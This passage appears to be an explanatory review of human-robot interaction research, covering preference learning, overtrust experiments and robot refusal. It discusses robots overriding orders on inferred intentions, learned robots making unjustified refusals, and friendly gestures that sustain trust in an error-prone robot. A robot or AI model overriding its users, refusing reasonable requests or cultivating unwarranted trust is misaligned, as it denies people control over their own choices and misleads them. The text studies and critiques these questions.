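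People's wishes varied a good deal. For the utensil, six of the twelve participants wanted broadly the same thing and the other six described five different variations, so a manufacturer could not have guessed one setting to suit them all. But the participants were judging a picture of what the robot had learned, and their answers might have been different if a knife had been moving past them.

### Learning while sharing the work

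Answering 100 questions is a lot to ask of a person. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (HRI 2026), Candon, Zhang and colleagues tried to learn preferences from what people do anyway. In their experiment, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than one ingredient on the shared work surface at a time.

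The robot gets two kinds of feedback. The person gives explicit feedback by pressing one of two buttons to mark the robot's last action as acceptable or unacceptable. Their own actions provide implicit feedback. If they put the cheese on first when they could have used the sauce, the robot counts this as evidence about the order they prefer. The robot looks for the weights that make all of this behaviour most probable under the noisy-rational model.

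The researchers ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, then had 21 people make three pizzas with a real robot. The table shows the average distance between the true and estimated weights. For the real participants, it also shows how often the learned preferences would have led the robot to choose a wrong action.

| Feedback used | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Wrong actions, real people |
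|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

In simulation, combining the two kinds of feedback clearly helped (p < .0001). With real people, the differences in error between the three methods were not significant (p = .07), and the person's actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong choices than both kinds of feedback together. The simulation was an easier test because the simulated people gave feedback at every step and chose their actions according to the same model that the robot used to interpret them. The errors in the two columns are not directly comparable, since the real participants made fewer pizzas.

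Candon and colleagues learned participants' preferences afterwards from recorded data, so nobody worked with a robot that had learned what they wanted. Participants had also picked their preference from a list before starting, which gave the researchers a right answer to measure against. People in their own kitchens may have vaguer preferences or change their minds while cooking.

### Instructions and intentions

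People can also say what they want, but they don't always mean it literally. Horter, in *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, imagines someone coming home and telling a robot carrying a heavy sack of groceries to "just toss it wherever". If the robot took this literally, it would throw the sack and break the eggs inside.

At HRI 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues presented a paper titled "Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?" It concerns a robot that is trying to give the person what they want, which is a separate problem from a robot refusing an order on ethical grounds.

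CHAI researchers had analysed a version of it in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). If people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences, a robot that correctly infers those preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. But when the robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot can do better by obeying. Suppose someone asks a robot to leave the groceries by the front door. The robot infers that they would rather have the milk in the fridge, and puts it there. But the groceries were for a neighbour, and the robot's model had no feature representing who they were for.

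A robot with a fairly good model of what a person wants can still do harm by overriding orders if the person rarely misspeaks. If 10 of every 100 orders are mistakes, and the robot overrides 8 of those along with 12 sensible orders, the person ends up with 14 bad outcomes instead of the 10 they would have had if the robot had always obeyed. Whether a robot should override an order depends on how often people misspeak, how well the robot reads them, and what is at stake. A robot that is unsure can also ask.

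### Assumptions about the person

Methods that learn from corrections assume that people correct a robot when it is wrong and leave it alone otherwise. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), an HRI user study, tested this assumption and found that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and to give a competent one corrections it did not need. A robot that treats the lack of a correction as approval could therefore learn less when it performs badly.

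Other assumptions remain untested. The 2018 HRI study showed that updating one feature at a time helps, but not that people intend to change one feature at a time. The test for missing features assumes that a person who wants to change a known feature will push efficiently. Someone with a tremor, or someone reaching from a wheelchair, may push at an odd angle even when they want to change a known feature. The robot would then discount their corrections or keep asking for new features, although they are among the people most likely to need its help.

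Candon and colleagues assume that people want the robot to follow the same preferences that guide their own actions. But a cook who leaves ingredients all over the counter may still want the robot to bring them one at a time. The pizza sessions lasted about 45 minutes and those for calibrated features no more than 90, so neither study could show whether a learned preference would still hold days later. People may also push differently once they notice that the robot is learning from them, for instance by exaggerating a correction to make sure it registers. The update would then overshoot, because it would treat the exaggerated push as the correction the person actually wanted.

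## When do people trust robots, and what should robots be allowed to do?

People who trust a robot too much may let its mistakes pass, even when it needs their corrections to learn, and people who trust it too little may not use it at all. Some researchers treat trust as an attitude and measure it with questionnaires. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024), a review of more than 250 HRI papers, quotes one such definition, in which trust consists of beliefs and expectations about the robot. Other researchers measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the robot's advice or do what it asks.

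How much people say they trust a machine can differ from how much they rely on it. A driver may call a satnav unreliable and still follow its instruction to turn left. Reliance matters more for safety. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance warrants, whatever people say about it afterwards.

### Following a faulty robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, measured both how much people trusted a robot and whether they did what it asked. Each participant met a home companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes in finding its way and in its spoken replies. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as people who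 met the working one. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of whether the robot was faulty on whether people did what it asked. If 20 people met each version, the difference would not be statistically significant even if 16 poured the juice for the working robot and 11 for the faulty one. The type of request did have a clear effect, and people were less willing to do things they could not undo.

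A year later, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged an emergency. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

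Everyone followed the robot, although it had already guided them badly and the researchers had expected people to abandon it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports 42 volunteers in total, most of them students, while a later HRI paper reports 26 in the main scenario. With no refusals among 26 people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 11%. In some trials the robot also made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. People then began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

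People behave differently in simulations. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of participants followed a robot towards an exit. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, and to fewer than 12% if participants also saw a crowd running the other way. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, reports that physical tests of such simulations have given mixed results.

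### Why did people comply?

Some participants may have been cooperating with the researchers. In *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, Salem and Dautenhahn (2015) report that several people in the home experiment followed the robot's instructions "because it was an experiment". Others described being on "autopilot", absorbed by the novelty. People may also have assumed that a university would not let them be harmed. That assumption would be hard to remove, because an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger.

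Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, avoided part of this problem by testing people who did not know they were in a study. They placed a small wheeled robot, driven by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in or out. In one version it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company. The researchers explained the study afterwards and asked people whether they wanted to be included.

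| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in with a delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone refused to let the plain robot in, so people do not obey robots automatically. They were much more likely to let a robot in when it had a plausible reason to be there. Of the 15 individuals and groups who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, 13 had let it in anyway. Some may have thought of the danger only when the researchers interviewed them, but any who thought of it at the time were relying on the robot without believing it was safe.

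The dormitory study had no human stranger asking to be let in, so it does not show that people trust robots more than they trust other people. In a 1999 US test, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas on 71 of 75 attempts.

In a fire, people may follow a robot because they feel they have no choice. In *More Than Trust*, a paper from the RO-MAN conference, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they would comply with a robot instead of whether they trusted it. In one online study of 50 people, 94% said they would follow an unfamiliar robot during a fire alarm, but only 26% would hand over their ID and 32% would unplug another robot's internet cable. One person wrote of the fire, "my only option is to follow". The researchers argue that an act shows trust only if the person faces a risk and feels free to refuse, which makes the ID request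 a better test than the fire. However, the participants only imagined these situations, and people in a real fire may have other reasons for complying.

The volunteers in the 2016 experiment could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, but only a third noticed it, according to Washburn and colleagues. Several said the robot seemed legitimate because of its lit-up sign.

These explanations call for different remedies. If people overestimate what the robot knows, it could tell them when it is unsure. If they haven't seen the other exit, a brighter exit sign would probably help more. Either way they are relying on a bad guide, so the "no choice" explanation affects what the experiment shows about their attitudes more than it affects how much danger they are in.

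Washburn and colleagues ran a related test in a university library. Students followed a delivery robot, which stopped at an emergency exit and beeped, but nobody opened the door. The students were unsure what they were meant to do, so this is weak evidence that they would have refused a clear request. Neither this test nor the dormitory study was close enough to the 2015 and 2016 experiments to count as a replication.

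### Can attention make up for mistakes?

People may forgive an error-prone robot if it seems interested in them. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, presented at HRI 2026, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search for cubes outdoors. Some cubes helped decipher a coded message. The competent dog found useful cubes, while the incompetent dog found only one. The attentive dog followed the students around, did a "happy dance" when they succeeded and lowered its head when they failed. The inattentive dog kept its distance and ignored them. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, and each student met one of the four combinations.

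Cognitive trust is an attitude, the belief that a robot is reliable and capable, and the researchers measured it with a questionnaire. They also measured reliance. After the search, each student solved nine visual puzzles, and before each answer the dog stood next to the option it recommended. It was wrong on five of the puzzles, and the researchers counted how often the students chose the same wrong answer.

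On both measures, the dog's attention made little difference when the dog was competent. When it was incompetent, students it had paid attention to followed more of its wrong answers (p = .05) and reported much more trust (p < .001) than students it had ignored. One student said of the dog's mistakes, "It was like me". Judging from the test statistics, the combined effect of competence and attention was about two and a half times as large on the questionnaire as on the puzzles.

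The students had little to lose and did not find out which answers were right. The researchers had also warned them that the dog was still learning. The attentive but incompetent dog did not differ significantly from the competent dogs on either measure, but with about 20 students in each group, that does not show that people trusted it just as much.

Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could use friendly gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. That would be useful if the errors were harmless and the worker would otherwise give up on a helpful machine. But in the experiment, the dog's attention led students to accept more of its wrong answers, even though following someone around a garden doesn't show skill at puzzles. A designer who took this advice could easily produce overtrust. Legible motion might work better because it can help people anticipate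 mistakes.

### When the robot stays

All of these encounters were short. Salem and Dautenhahn could not tell whether people would stay on "autopilot" once they were used to a robot. They worried that if people did, a faulty robot might, for example, remind someone with dementia to take the same dose of medicine several times.

Two of the best-paper awards for user studies at HRI 2026 went to research on robots in everyday places, according to HRI's awards list. Jan Ole Rixen, Kathrin Gerling and Barbara Bruno studied how a robot was integrated into an inclusive daycare over the long term. Their ethnography, a study based on observing daily life where it happens, covered both caregivers and children. Zhao Zhao's "Expensive, Limited, and Still Here" is about robots that stay in family homes even though they are expensive and can do little.

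Whether people keep a robot is a separate outcome from either kind of trust. A family might be fond of a robot they would never rely on, or keep it because a child would miss it. In a daycare, the decision may rest with a caregiver who would not be a participant in a laboratory experiment on children. A questionnaire given after an hour with a robot would not capture the family's reasons or the caregiver's influence.

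### Should a robot ever refuse?

People may judge a robot's choices by different standards from a person's. In the HRI paper *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a human or robot repair worker diverted it towards one. They expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed it more than the human if it did not. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

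Everyone in the story knew what would happen, but a real robot would have to guess. The result is therefore a poor argument for building robots that sacrifice people, though it suggests that a robot cannot avoid blame by doing nothing.

More often, a robot might get an order that is merely dangerous, such as lifting a crate too heavy for it. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), presented at HRI 2026, uses a simulation to compare ways of handling such orders. The robot receives an imperfect estimate of each command's risk. It can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. The table compares two fixed rules with a robot that learned by trial and error.

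| How the robot decides | Risky commands that led to harm | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 70.2% | 0 | – |
| Refuses above a fixed risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Learned by trial and error | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

These figures strongly support letting robots refuse, but the learned robot also made about four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with about one for the fixed rule. Robots trained this way did worse with unfamiliar simulated users and added disturbances. In that test, 9.9% of risky commands led to harm, and the robots refused about 28 times per episode. The method with the lowest rate of harm, 8.3%, blocked the robot from obeying commands judged too risky, and it led to even more refusals.

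Someone who cannot easily leave their bed may depend on a robot to bring a hot drink. If it refuses, they go without the drink and don't get to decide for themselves what risk to take. People can also predict what a robot will do if it reliably obeys. Its owner may know things that the robot does not, as with the neighbour's groceries. An order to stop deserves special treatment, because obeying it is usually safe and the order may be the only way to correct the robot's mistake.

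Kuzmenko and Shvai also found that refusing with an explanation helped to sustain trust. In their simulation, though, trust is a number that changes by a formula:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + S − H + E

Here λ sets how quickly trust fades, S is a bonus for a safe outcome, H is a penalty for harm and E is a bonus for an explanation. A robot that explains its refusals therefore gains trust because the formula includes a bonus for it. How far this applies to people depends on the survey the researchers used to set the bonuses and penalties.

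In that survey, 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, read ten short scenarios. In each one, the robot obeyed a dangerous order, refused with concern for people's safety, or refused and offered an alternative. Average trust ratings were 2.84 out of 7 for obeying, 6.11 for refusing with concern and 6.20 for refusing and offering an alternative. Every order was clearly risky, so the survey cannot show how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable request. It also did not include a robot that refused without giving a reason, so it offers no direct evidence that explanations help.

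The simulation's "balanced" level of trust, about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, also came from the survey. It is meant to discourage both too little trust and too much, but it is just the average of all the ratings. If more of the scenarios had shown the robot refusing, the balanced level would have been higher. The learned robot reached 0.98 on this scale, which is overtrust by the simulation's own standard.

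The definition of a justified refusal also has a problem. It depends on a risk threshold that rises when the simulated person is distrustful or unhappy. Kuzmenko and Shvai say a higher threshold makes refusal more likely, but under their simple rules, the robot refuses when the risk is above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore make the robot obey a command with a risk of 0.6 that it would previously have refused.

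Work by Gordon Briggs and Christina Wasylyshyn also gives some support to the idea that a refusal should come with an alternative. Their report, which won HRI's award for the best late-breaking report of 2026, suggests that people may find a robot more trustworthy if it adds something constructive when it rejects a command.

Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati addressed a related question at the same meeting in their alt.HRI paper "When Robots Should Break The Rules". Breaking a rule is different from refusing an order. A robot that refuses an order to lift an overweight crate is following a safety rule, while a hospital robot that enters a restricted corridor because a nurse has called for help is breaking a rule to obey. A designer who wants obedient robots therefore has to decide whether they should obey the rule or the person when the two conflict.

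### Whose robots?

These decisions also depend on who does the research and whom they study. Two more alt.HRI papers from 2026 raise the challenge in their titles: "Whose Robots? A Scientific Oligarchy in HRI Research?" by Amol Deshmukh, and "Responsible Humanoids: A Contradiction In Terms?" by Séverin Lemaignan and eleven co-authors.

American contributions dominate in Bartneck's analysis, which supports the charge that HRI is narrow. The large share of authors who had submitted only one paper is less clear evidence, because it could mean either that newcomers get in easily or that a small core stays while everyone else leaves.

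The trust experiments drew on a narrow range of people. Manor's participants were undergraduates at one university, most of Robinette's were college students, and Booth's were mainly people going in and out of two Harvard dormitories. None of these groups resembles the older or disabled people who might depend most on a robot at home. Atuhurra found slightly better samples across HRI papers from 2020 to 2023. They recruited fairly balanced numbers of women and men, and 26% of the studies had more than 100 participants, but few involved children. Two commercial robots, Nao and Pepper, appeared regularly, so some findings about robots in general may apply only to those two.

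One concern about humanoids is that people may obey them because of how they look. When Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions, 93% said they would follow a robot with a partly human shape in a fire, compared with 79% for a small box on wheels. Some compared the first robot to a policeman and mentioned its broad shoulders, which have no bearing on whether it can find the exit. But more people said they would hand their ID to the box on wheels, which some found cute.

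HRI's 2026 programme included some of this criticism. It listed full papers on disability justice and on queer people's views of robot companions. A paper on designing delivery robots together with disabled people received an honourable mention. People who take part in a design study have some influence over the robot, but they may still have no say in whether to build it.
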